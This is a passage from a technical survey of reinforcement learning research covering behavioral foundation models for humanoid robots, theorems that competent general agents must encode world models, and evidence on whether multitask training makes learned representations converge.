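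The robot also withstood kicks and pushes, and stood up after someone pulled it to the ground. These real-world results are mostly demonstrations without success rates. In simulation, Li and colleagues compared the deployable model with an idealized version that saw the full state and faced no random variation in physics. The deployable model was 2.5 percent worse at following motions, 10.7 percent worse at reaching poses and 25.9 percent worse at maximizing rewards. Rewards were therefore the least reliable prompts. For a reward prompt, the agent computes z from a random sample of states, and for one reward, some samples led to very poor behavior.

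Searching over z can also help when the initial response is inadequate. While standing on one leg with a 4-kilogram weight attached to its torso, the robot lost its balance within five seconds. After a search in a simulation with the same weight, it balanced for more than 15 seconds with no change to its networks.

### How reward-agnostic are these robots?

FB-CPR and BFM-Zero train without the user's reward, but their policies still depend on rewards that the designers chose. BFM-Zero adds safety penalties, such as one for straining a joint near its limit, and its policy maximizes the sum of the task, style and safety values.

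Suppose a user asks for speed, and a strange hopping gait has a task value of 10 while an ordinary run has 9. If hopping loses 3 points for style and running loses none, the robot runs. Most users would prefer this, but it isn't the best policy for the reward they gave. The policy can be even further from the best one on tasks that need movements no person would make. The optimality guarantee for exact FB representations no longer applies, because the policy is also optimized for style.

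The state in both models is also limited to the robot's own body, with no information about cups, doors or other people. "Any reward" therefore means any reward based on the body's position and movement, and the agent can represent even those rewards only approximately.

Motion recordings are not always available. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained FB for a four-legged robot without them. When the agent explored by choosing random task vectors, its experience became less varied over time and it learned to drag its feet. A reward for natural movement reduced the dragging but worsened exploration and task performance, probably because standing still scored well. They solved this by having the agent practice reaching states it had rarely visited, and the resulting policies worked on the real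 robot. The designers still had to choose what counts as natural movement.

### Stored policies or planning

The same reward-free recordings can also train a model for planning. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang et al., 2025) compared the two uses on 23 datasets from simple navigation tasks. Its planner encodes the current image as a vector and predicts how each action will change that vector. To reach a goal, it searches for actions predicted to bring the vector close to the goal's, takes the first action and plans again.

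They tested it against five methods that store policies, four of which learn to reach goals. Like METRA, the fifth method, HILP, learns both a space where distance reflects travel time and a policy for moving in any direction through that space.

With plentiful, good data from two connected rooms, the planner did worst, reaching 80 percent of goals, while the goal-reaching methods reached 86 to 96 percent and HILP reached 100 percent. When no recording showed the agent passing through the door, HILP still reached every goal, but the planner fell to 34 percent and the goal-reaching methods to between 8 and 26 percent.

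The planner did better when the situation changed. It learned more from small datasets, succeeding almost half the time with only a few thousand transitions. It was also better than HILP at escaping a pursuer, which required only reversing the sign of the planning objective. In the hardest test, agents trained on a few maze layouts had to navigate new ones. Every method could master a single fixed maze, but only the planner reliably handled unfamiliar layouts, even after training on just five. A likely reason is that a rule such as "walls block movement" holds in every maze, while a stored policy depends on where particular walls lead.

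Planning was about 100 times slower than using a stored policy. Sobal and colleagues also caution that their agents were single points moving in simple worlds, so the results may not apply to physical robots.

V-JEPA 2, published in 2025 by Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta, used video to train a planning model for real robots. The researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the features of hidden parts of each clip. Such video shows how scenes change but not which motor commands would cause those changes, so they trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effect of each action on the video features. Robot arms in two laboratories then planned toward goals given as pictures, with no training data from those laboratories and no task rewards. The arms picked up and moved unfamiliar objects in about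 65 to 80 percent of attempts. Performance was sensitive to camera position, and a picture can specify only some of the tasks that a reward can.

### When pretraining fails

Poor data coverage can lead an agent to overestimate the value of actions it has never seen. FB updates its predictions using the action its current policy would take next, even if no recording contains that action. The network must then estimate the action's value without data, and because the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick overestimated ones. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that in a maze, FB's predicted values rose as the data became smaller or less varied, although it performed poorly. In another test, he removed every leftward move from the recordings. FB reached neither of two goals, while a version that lowered the values of unrecorded actions reached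 both by combining the remaining moves.

Further training doesn't necessarily make up for poor pretraining data. Models that Jeen pretrained on a small set of random behavior and then trained on good data did no better than models trained from scratch on the good data.

Changes in dynamics cause a different problem. Suppose half the recordings come from a dry floor and half from an icy one, and the state doesn't include friction. FB then learns a mixture of the two outcomes, which is wrong for both floors. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2026) show in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* that this makes policies for different conditions interfere with each other. They added a network that infers the current conditions from context, and separated the task vectors by condition. This gave up to twice the return of the methods they compared it with, including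 under conditions absent from training.

Finally, a task may involve something absent from the data. If a robot has never climbed a ladder and the only reward is at the top, every recorded reward is 0, so FB's task vector z is 0 and the robot has no reason to prefer any action. Searching over z can help only if some policy in the family happens to reach the ladder. BFM-Zero followed many of the 175 test motions from a separate collection, but these were still human movements. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the range and quality of the robot's behavior depend on the training motions.

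## Whether agents that serve many tasks must contain a world model

Unlike a planner, an agent that only stores policies has no part that predicts the next state. But if the agent can handle enough goals, its policy might still contain the same information as a transition model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy must contain this information for certain kinds of agents and goals.

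### The premises

The theorem is about a controlled Markov process, so there is no reward function. It rests on these assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities don't change over time.
- The world is "communicating", which means that the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state.
- The agent is deterministic and goal-conditioned. Given a goal and the history so far, it always picks the same action.
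- The agent is competent. For every goal up to depth n, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

A simple goal is a set of states or actions that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form sequences, and an agent achieves a composite goal by completing any one of several sequences. The depth n of a composite goal is the length of its longest sequence. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the best possible robot succeeds 80 percent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60 percent of the time.

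The list includes nothing about how the agent was trained or how it works inside. The conclusion is that anyone who can query the policy can compute every transition probability to within a known error.

### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose that each time a robot pulls a stiff lever, a gate opens with probability P = 0.7. An observer who doesn't know P gives the robot a composite goal with two alternatives. The robot can press the red button and then pull the lever ten times with at most k openings, or press the blue button and then pull it ten times with more than k openings. The robot can't influence how often the lever works, so the best it can do is choose the more likely alternative before the first pull.

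The observer repeats the question for different values of k. The number of openings follows a binomial distribution, so the chances are:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | blue |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | blue |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | red |

An optimal robot switches from blue to red at k = 7, so the observer estimates P as 7/10. A switch at 7 is possible only if P lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pulls would narrow this range. The observer needs to see only the robot's first action and never has to watch it pull the lever. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition table.

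The robot doesn't have to be optimal. With δ = 0.2, it may choose the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least 80 percent as likely as the other. The two likelihoods aren't that close in any row of the table, so the switch still comes at exactly 7. With δ = 0.5, it could come at 6, 7 or 8.

The proof needs the world to be communicating because the robot has to return to the lever after every pull. If one action drops the robot into a pit it can't leave, the robot can't try that action ten times, so this method gives no estimate for that action.

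### How accurate the recovered model is

Ten tries make a goal of depth 21, since each try involves reaching the lever and then getting a particular result, and the opening button adds one more step. In terms of the depth n, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and n = 51, which allows 25 tries, the error bound is 0.1. Deeper goals can offset a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) must still reveal the same probability to within 0.1 if it maintains that rate for goals of depth 501. When δ is close to 0 and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/n.

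The bound is weak for rare events. With P = 0.01 and the same 25 tries, it is about 0.02, twice the probability. There is a 78 percent chance that the event never happens in 25 tries, so an optimal agent prefers "at most 0" from the start. It would make the same choices for any P below about 0.027, including 0. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited depth or some failures may never have to learn certain rare transitions.

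Other goals could reveal more about a rare event. If the world contains a fair coin, an observer can make the agent choose between trying once for the rare event and trying for a run of heads. The probability of six heads in a row is about 0.016 and of seven about 0.008, so an optimal agent's choices would show that P lies between those numbers. The proof doesn't use such comparisons, and not every world has a suitable coin.

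### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behavior. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the competence assumption for any δ below 1. Still, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly as n^(−1/2), where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall stayed within 4 percent.

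For the agents with the most data, the average error was 0.066 when the queries used goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 from depth 200 on. The error probably stopped falling because the agents had limited data. Ten thousand steps spread over 100 state-action pairs give about 100 observations of each, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03.

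These agents planned with a transition model that they had estimated from their data. The extraction program was given only their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of the extraction. But it can't show that an agent built without a model acquires one, because every agent had a model from the beginning.

### Goals for the next step only

The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step" without its choices limiting what any transition probability could be. Suppose one switch turns on a lamp with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6. The agent only has to know that the first switch is better, and it would act the same way if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Any set of such choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions have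 the same effect, whatever the transition probabilities are.

A world with 20 states has about a million sets of target states, so an agent can serve a million goals perfectly without a world model. The number of tasks alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent has one. The lever queries are informative because answering them requires the agent to compare totals over many steps.

### Agents that choose at random

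Many practical agents choose actions with some randomness, which the original theorem excludes. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents if δ is below 1/2. The observer now looks for the value of k at which the agent's more probable first action changes. The limit of 1/2 comes from the either-or form of the queries. An agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives succeeds half the time, because their chances add up to 1. That is always at least half as often as the best agent, even though the coin-tossing agent's choices reveal nothing about the lever.

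The guarantee is also weaker for stochastic agents. For P = 0.5 and 25 tries, the new bound is about 0.18 at δ = 0 and 0.28 at δ = 0.4, compared with 0.10 and 0.13 for deterministic agents.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The lever query for ten tries lists all 1,024 possible sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes uses goals that list only two sequences, a run of successes and a run of failures. With P = 0.7, the probability is 0.34 for three openings in a row, 0.30 for one failure, and 0.24 for four openings in a row. An optimal robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. Those two choices place P between 0.68 and 0.72. The estimation error shrinks at least as fast as log n/n, where n is the length of the runs, and the method also works for agents with δ below 1/2. The method can therefore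 recover the world's transition probabilities from an agent that falls well short of handling every composite goal.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the competence assumption differently, requiring only a low average shortfall over the lever-type queries. This is closer to the experiment, where the agents did well on average but failed some goals. The proof treats each query as a bet. If the two alternatives have chances of 0.9 and 0.1, an agent that picks the wrong one a quarter of the time loses 22 percent of its possible success. If the chances are 0.51 and 0.49, it loses only 1 percent at the same error rate. An agent with a low average shortfall must therefore get most of the lopsided bets right, and those answers are enough to estimate P approximately.

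Both the shortfall and the resulting error are averages over every combination of state, action and next state, including next states the action never leads to, so small values are less impressive than they look. In a world with 20 states, guessing 0 for every transition gives an average error of 0.05, because the 20 probabilities for each state and action add up to 1. Part of Nayebi's bound also depends on the shortfall alone and doesn't shrink with more tries.

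### Hidden states

When the agent can't see the full state, the result depends on how the goals are specified. Cifuentes lets goals refer to the true state even though the agent sees only observations, and proves that the transition probabilities P are still recoverable. The proof holds even in a world where every state looks the same, because the goals have no deadline and wandering at random is therefore an optimal way to carry out the lever queries. The agent will eventually take the right action in the right state the required number of times, though it can't tell when it has done so. Its only informed decision is the first one, which requires knowing P. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if slow success counts for less.

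People usually set goals that the agent can check. Suppose the lever has a hidden condition, good or bad, chosen at random with equal chances before every pull. The lever opens the gate with probability 0.9 in the good condition and 0.5 in the bad one, and the robot sees only the gate. For any goal about the gate, this lever behaves exactly like one that always works with probability 0.7, or one whose two conditions give 0.8 and 0.6. We can therefore recover the 0.7 from an optimal robot's choices, but not the 0.9 and 0.5. If every state produced the same observation, no goal about observations would depend on the transitions, so we couldn't recover anything about them from the robot's choices.

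Hidden conditions that last over several pulls do produce observable differences. If the condition stays the same for two pulls, the gate opens both times with probability 0.53 for the lever with opening probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and 0.50 for the lever with 0.8 and 0.6. Nayebi uses such differences to show that an agent that does well on tests about future observations must have a memory that separates histories leading to clearly different predictions. For instance, after several openings in a row, it must give another opening a higher probability if the lever's condition lasts. This result is weaker than showing that the hidden transition table can be recovered, but it applies to many more realistic situations.

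### Competence in some places only

The assumption that an agent is competent at every goal becomes harder to meet as the goals get deeper. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no suboptimal deterministic agent of a certain kind can keep its failure rate below a fixed level at all depths. Suppose an agent succeeds at some task 90 percent as often as the best agent. If a deeper goal requires doing the task 22 times in a row, returning to the start each time, the agent achieves that goal just under 10 percent as often as the best agent (0.9²²).

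Richens and colleagues set a maximum depth, so this doesn't contradict them. The proof also applies only to agents whose choices depend solely on the current state and the goal, and it treats every repetition as if the agent faced the short task again. An agent with memory could behave differently when it receives the longer goal. Still, the example shows why a single failure rate for all goals describes a real agent poorly, since the agent may excel in one part of its world and fail in another.

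Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. Their queries offer exactly r successes or exactly r + 1, and the switch point again gives an estimate. If the agent's failure rate on these queries is δ, which must be below 1/2, the error is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ),

where n is now the number of tries. For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and 25 tries, this is about 0.02, compared with 0.1 for the general bound of Richens and colleagues. But the second term doesn't shrink with more tries. At δ = 0.1, the older bound becomes the better one after about 250.

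The researchers certify a transition if the agent's choices are consistent with the chosen δ. Their algorithm needs the true transition probability, or a very good estimate of it, to check this. It can therefore audit an agent in a simulator whose probabilities are known, but it isn't guaranteed to discover an unknown probability. It also examines only the agent's first actions, so it doesn't test whether the agent can carry out the rest of the goal.

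In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. Like the agents in the earlier experiment, this one planned with a model estimated from limited data.

They also prove that outside the certified transitions, an observer can recover a wrong model. For example, a robot that switches at k = 3 for the lever with P = 0.7 is incompetent, but it would look competent in a world where the lever works 30 percent of the time. An observer who sees only the robot's choices can't tell which world it is in.

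In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion about larger actions such as "pick up the orange block". An affordance is a state paired with an action that has its intended result in that state. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. They prove that a deterministic agent competent at deep goals made up of such actions must encode a partial world model, which covers the affordances and may cover nothing else.

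The guarantee holds even if the agent fails badly on a random fraction of goals. If the agent is optimal on each goal with probability at least 0.9, independently of the others, and the goals have depth 100, the typical error is about 0.05, and the chance that the error exceeds 0.15 is at most about 1.5 percent.

The experiments in the same paper test whether partial models are useful. A language model predicted the results of a simulated robot's actions on a table with three blocks. When the search considered only actions that the language model had listed as possible, the robot finished in five steps on average. When the search considered all actions, the robot never finished within ten steps. The researchers imposed this restriction with written instructions, so the experiment doesn't test whether a competent agent develops a partial model.

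### Agents built for ordinary rewards

The goals in the original proof depend on history. For example, "at most seven openings in ten pulls" depends on all ten pulls, so a reward for the current state and action can't express it unless the state includes a counter. For ten pulls, the counter must distinguish 66 combinations of pulls and openings, and the state must also record which button the robot pressed first. Successor features and forward-backward (FB) representations normally handle rewards defined on the original states, so the theorem doesn't automatically cover them.

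A simple example shows that this gap matters. Suppose a television changes between two channels with probability 0.1 at each step, and a robot can press either of two buttons, neither of which affects the television. Rewards can depend on the channel and the button. Because the buttons don't affect future states, the best policy for any such reward is to press whichever button gives the higher immediate reward. A robot that follows this rule is optimal for every reward on state-action pairs, yet its policy contains no information about how often the channel changes. It would need that information for a goal that depended on the number of channel changes over ten steps.

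An observer can learn more from ordinary rewards when the actions have different effects. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that takes it to a prize room with probability P and otherwise to an empty room, or it can go straight to the empty room and collect a reward c at once. Both rooms lead back to the start. If the prize is worth 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, pulling the lever is better when 0.9P is greater than c. With P = 0.7, an optimal robot stops pulling the lever when c rises above 0.63, so an observer who varies c can work out P from the point where the robot switches.

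An agent that must predict values needs more knowledge than one that only chooses actions. The robot with the television can press the right button without knowing how often the channel changes, but it can't predict how much reward it will collect. This is why an accurate successor table determines the transitions under its policy, and why a planner that must get every value right for every reward needs the true model. So if serving a reward means only acting well, some agents can serve every ordinary reward without containing a world model.

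### Implicit models and missing causes

Where the theorem does apply, the model can take an unusual form. A robot could store its answers to the lever queries as a list: blue for k = 0 to 6, red for k = 7 to 10. The list doesn't include the number 0.7, but anyone can estimate it from the point where the answers change from blue to red. Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy contains the information. They don't show that the agent has a separate part that predicts the next state, or that it plans with those predictions. Whether a person could understand the model inside the agent is a separate question.

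Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers apply "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and dynamics models, and that even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a model. In this broad sense, nearly every useful agent has a world model. The theorem is more informative because it specifies what the agent must contain and how large the error can be.

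Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Model-free training may still produce such an agent, but its policy will then contain a world model. The theorem doesn't settle whether it is easier to learn that model directly or as a by-product of learning to act.

A transition table also leaves out some causal knowledge. Suppose the robot's room has a lamp and a light meter, and both change in the same time step when the robot presses the switch. To achieve its goals there, the robot only needs to know that pressing the switch leads to a lit lamp and a high reading. The table doesn't show whether the lamp raises the meter's reading or the meter turns on the lamp. The robot would need to know this to predict whether the lamp will still work if someone covers the meter.

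Adapting to a changed world in this way is called domain generalization, while handling new goals in the same world is task generalization. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had earlier shown that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its world must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues point out that domain generalization therefore requires strictly more knowledge than task generalization.

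Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities doesn't generally answer questions about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose two levers each open a gate half the time, and a robot pulls the left one but the gate stays shut. If both levers depend on the same hidden latch, the right one wouldn't have opened the gate either. If the latch always lets exactly one of them work, the right one would have opened it. The transition probabilities are identical in both cases, so knowing them isn't enough to determine whether the right lever would have worked.

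### Older arguments for and against models

"Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, proves a much weaker result than its title states. People still often cite it as proof that successful control requires a world model. According to Richens and colleagues, the paper shows under strong assumptions that a regulator must respond to each state in one fixed way if it makes its surroundings as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby count this fixed response as a model, even though it can be the same for every state. If a room loses heat at a steady rate, a heater that always runs at medium power can keep the temperature constant, but its setting gives no information about what would happen at high power.

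*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) adds that the original theorem covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. It proves a new version that covers all good regulators, using a different definition of a model. In this version the model may be trivial, which is how the paper explains why many simulated creatures in artificial life research manage their tasks with no apparent internal model. The theorem of Richens and colleagues avoids this weakness because it applies only to agents that are competent at many goals. A heater with one fixed setting would give the same answer to every lever-type query and would fail badly on some of them.

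The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued the opposite in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). He held that the world is its own best model, so a robot can behave intelligently by repeatedly sensing and reacting, with no internal description of its surroundings. Many agents trained without an explicit model have since learned to handle a wide range of tasks, which supports part of his case. The theorem doesn't contradict him about robots with a few fixed jobs, such as wandering without hitting anything, or about whether designers should build explicit models.

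Sensing and reacting are not enough for the lever query. The robot has to press the red or the blue button before it pulls the lever, and it can't tell how often the lever works by looking at it. A robot that could first pull the lever a hundred times might start with no idea of P and learn it on the spot. The theorem applies to agents that must choose correctly without such practice.

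## Whether generality makes learned representations less alien

An agent can contain a world model, as the robot with the stored list of button colors does, without having concepts that people understand. The argument that generality also makes an agent's concepts less alien has four premises:

1. An agent with a single reward can group states in ways that are foreign to people.
2. Each further task rules out some of those groupings.
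3. The groupings that survive many tasks reflect the structure of the world.
4. People can understand that structure.

The argument resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture that very different learners will arrive at the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured.

### What a single task leads to

Learned representations can group states in strange ways, as in Lehnert and Littman's grid world, where the value-predictive representation merged corners that were far apart. But a network may learn a familiar representation of its world even when its only task would allow a stranger one.

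Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built a small world to study this. It consists of 5,075 real cities, each with a random identification number. Seven tasks ask geometric questions about them:

- the distance between two cities;
- the area of a triangle of three cities;
- the angle that three cities form;
- the compass direction from one city to another;
- whether a city lies inside the outline of a group of others;
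- the perimeter of a polygon of cities;
- whether two lines between cities cross.

Park trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on a million questions and answers per task. The training data contained only identification numbers and answers, not coordinates.

Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities differently depending on the task. The distance task produced thread-like shapes, the angle task a smooth sheet, the compass task separate clusters, and the outline task a diffuse cloud. Even two networks trained on the same task could differ considerably if they started from different random weights.

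These results partly support the first premise, but they also give a reason to doubt it. Park fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal numbers chosen to predict a known quantity, and could recover each city's coordinates from most of the single-task networks. (No network learned the crossing task when trained on it alone.) So a single task was often enough to produce something a person could read as a map.

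However, these tasks are unusually demanding because each requires both a city's latitude and its longitude. A network that only had to determine which of two cities was farther north could discard longitude, just as the robot that only had to stand on the right could discard the lamp. A probe also finds only what the investigator looks for. When Park viewed the same representations from other angles, the representations differed substantially in directions that the probes didn't use.

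### Fewer solutions, but not necessarily similar ones

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call the second premise the multitask scaling hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that solve more tasks have fewer possible solutions. The paper links it to the contravariance principle from neuroscience, under which harder tasks have a smaller and less varied set of solutions. For example, many different networks can tell a square from a circle on a gray background, but far fewer can recognize a thousand kinds of object in photographs.

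Requiring an agent to do task B as well as task A can't enlarge the set of solutions, because any agent that can do both can also do A. But the remaining solutions can still be very different from one another.

Suppose the robot labels each of the four states of the lamp room with two binary digits, which it can do in 4⁴ = 256 ways. To predict its reward for standing on the right, it only has to give left-hand states different labels from right-hand states, and 84 of the labelings do so. To predict every possible reward, it needs four different labels, which leaves 24 labelings. Adding tasks therefore rules out some representations. But only 8 of the 24 use one digit for the robot's side and the other for the lamp. In the other 16, one digit has the same value for "left with the lamp on" and "right with the lamp off", and the opposite value for the other two states. Further tasks about these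 four states can't rule out those 16, because all 24 labelings contain the same information.

Nayebi reaches a similar limit for agents that perform almost perfectly on the same tasks. If neither agent stores more than it needs, the two must draw the same distinctions, but only "up to invertible recoding", so each may encode them differently. Whether real networks end up with similar codes therefore depends on how they learn as well as on their tasks.

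In Park's experiment, networks trained on two tasks developed more similar representations than networks trained on one. Park compared networks using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which computes how similar every pair of cities is inside each network and compares the two sets of similarities. A score of 1 means that the arrangements are identical except for rotation and uniform scaling. Some pairs of single-task networks scored as low as 0.48. When each network learned two tasks, networks trained on different task pairs all scored above 0.84 with each other in the main comparison. In the later layers, networks with no task in common averaged about 0.85, and adding a third task raised this only slightly.

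Neither better performance nor more training explains the change, since the single-task networks were also accurate on their own tasks and every network was trained on 42 million examples in total. The crossing task also became learnable when Park paired it with any other task. A network trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in something close to a world map, which was visible without a probe. Park calls this partial evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis, because all the networks were small and had the same architecture.

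*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect even closer agreement. Suppose one network has two units that receive x and y, and another has two units that receive x + y and x − y. A linear map converts either pair of inputs into the other. Each unit then passes on its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. The first network's outputs bend along the lines x = 0 and y = 0, while the second's bend along the diagonals, so no linear map can convert one pair of outputs into the other. If two networks match linearly both before and after such a step, their individual units must also match, apart from order and scale.

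This argument covers only the units that the task uses. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the minimum number of units in a layer that a network must use to solve it. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80, at least 80 must have counterparts in the other network. They also prove that a match at the last layer generally spreads to the earlier layers if neither network has redundant units.

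It is unclear how far these conditions hold in practice. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether trained networks and brains are free of redundancy, and whether learning avoids the rare combinations of weights for which the backward spread fails. In transformers, the match between individual units also doesn't extend to the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. Park took all of the city representations from the residual stream.

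The theory also concerns how much a task demands, which is different from the number of tasks. An agent can serve a million one-step goals without a world model, and a single hard task may determine most of a network. Generality makes learned representations less alien only if the additional tasks impose new requirements.

### Whether the surviving structure belongs to the world

Two networks could agree because they share a design or a training set, even if neither reflects the world. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) makes a stronger case for the third premise. It studies worlds with a few hidden factors, such as a fruit's ripeness and calorie content, that the agent observes only through noisy and scrambled measurements. A disentangled representation gives each factor its own direction, at right angles to the others. An agent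 with such a representation could learn to recognize ripe bananas and then recognize ripe mangoes without further training.

In each task, the agent must judge whether the hidden state lies on one side of a boundary. Suppose the hidden factors are a robot's two coordinates on a floor, its average sensor reading has a typical error of 10 centimeters, and one task is to judge whether it has passed a certain line. If the correct probability that it has is 0.84, the average reading must be about 10 centimeters past the line. If the probability is 0.98, the reading must be about 20 centimeters past. A second line in another direction gives a second distance, and the two distances fix the position. An agent that gives the right probabilities must therefore contain an estimate of its position, even if it was never trained to produce one.

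Vafidis and colleagues prove this for any number of factors, as long as there are at least as many tasks as factors and the boundaries point in enough different directions. With the usual S-shaped output functions, a linear probe can read the estimate. If the boundaries are random and the tasks greatly outnumber the factors, the factors' directions are also at right angles to each other. The proof needs noise because, with perfect sensors, every answer would be a certain yes or no, which gives the side of the boundary but not the distance from it.

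Experiments mostly agreed with the theory. With two factors, a probe fitted on three quarters of the possible states predicted the factors in the remaining quarter with a median r² of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. Prediction was poor when there were fewer tasks than factors. Transformers predicted the factors almost perfectly once there were as many tasks as factors, while simpler recurrent networks often needed more tasks. Adding noise during training lowered accuracy on the training tasks but improved predictions about unfamiliar states.

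The theorem recovers the hidden state, but it doesn't identify the factors that people would name. If ripeness and calorie content have directions at right angles and equal scales, so do their sum and their difference. When the task boundaries point equally in all directions, the tasks favor neither pair. Individual units in the trained networks also responded to mixtures of the factors, so an engineer who inspected one unit at a time wouldn't have found a unit that represented ripeness alone.

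### Evidence from large models

Huh and colleagues propose that large networks with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they call the platonic representation, after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models, despite having trained on text rather than images.

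"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proves that networks that learn which observations tend to occur together arrive at the same similarities between events, whether they receive images or sentences. The proof assumes an idealized world in which every observation preserves all information about the underlying event. Real observations lose information. A photograph can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption omits most of what is in a photograph. In line with this, longer and more detailed captions increased the similarity between language and vision models.

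The similarity was small in absolute terms. The measure counts how many of an item's nearest neighbors in one model are also its nearest neighbors in the other. The best score was 0.16, equivalent to 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 for a single pair of layers and 1,024 items, so the overlap is clearly more than chance, though most neighbors differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the mismatch is noise or a real difference. They add that systems built for one purpose may not converge, and that robotics has not yet shown the same convergence as vision and language. The robotics exception matters here because most of the agents discussed so far control a body or move through a space.

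*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. CKA can give unrelated representations a positive score if they have many dimensions relative to the number of examples. In this data set, some models had eight times as many dimensions as examples. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs that could match by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. Since larger models tend to be wider and deeper, their scores rise even if their representations are no more alike.

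To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, then repeated the entire comparison, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and set the zero point at the score that only 5 percent of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. If the zero point is 0.3, for example, a raw score of 0.4 becomes (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.14.

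After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 across 204 pairs of vision and language models, and CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for shared nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that models' representations increasingly match in which items are near each other, but not in distances or overall arrangement. Similarly, two maps might show the same towns as closest to Lyon but differ in how far away those towns are and where Lyon lies relative to Tokyo.

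This is a weaker form of the platonic hypothesis, and it gives only limited support to the third premise. Shared neighborhoods may let a person recognize that a network groups pictures of dogs together, but they don't guarantee that different networks have a common direction for size or age.

Park's city scores also come from CKA, but the same problem probably doesn't explain them. The networks were all the same size, and Park compared matching layers. With about 4,500 cities and 256 dimensions, the score from chance should be roughly 0.06 at most, and it would affect single-task and multi-task networks alike.

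### New facts outside the shared map

A second part of Park's experiment exposed a different weakness. Park took the network that had learned all seven tasks and added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called Atlantis. Park then trained it on 100,000 questions about Atlantis from a single task, along with some of its original questions so that it wouldn't forget them. If the network used one map for everything, learning where the new cities were should have helped it with every task.

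After learning about Atlantis from angle questions, the network also improved considerably at the other tasks, but after learning from distance questions, it could use the new cities only for distances. Park calls distance a "divergent" task because training on distance alone had produced the representations least like those of the other single-task networks.

Park then trained the network on pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks alone, but pairs that included distance generally did worse. After training on those pairs, probes fitted to the original cities also misplaced Atlantis, with errors nearly ten times as large as after training on pairs without distance. A network that had Atlantis in its training data from the beginning placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location itself was not the problem. A network with about four times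 as many parameters had the same difficulty with distance.

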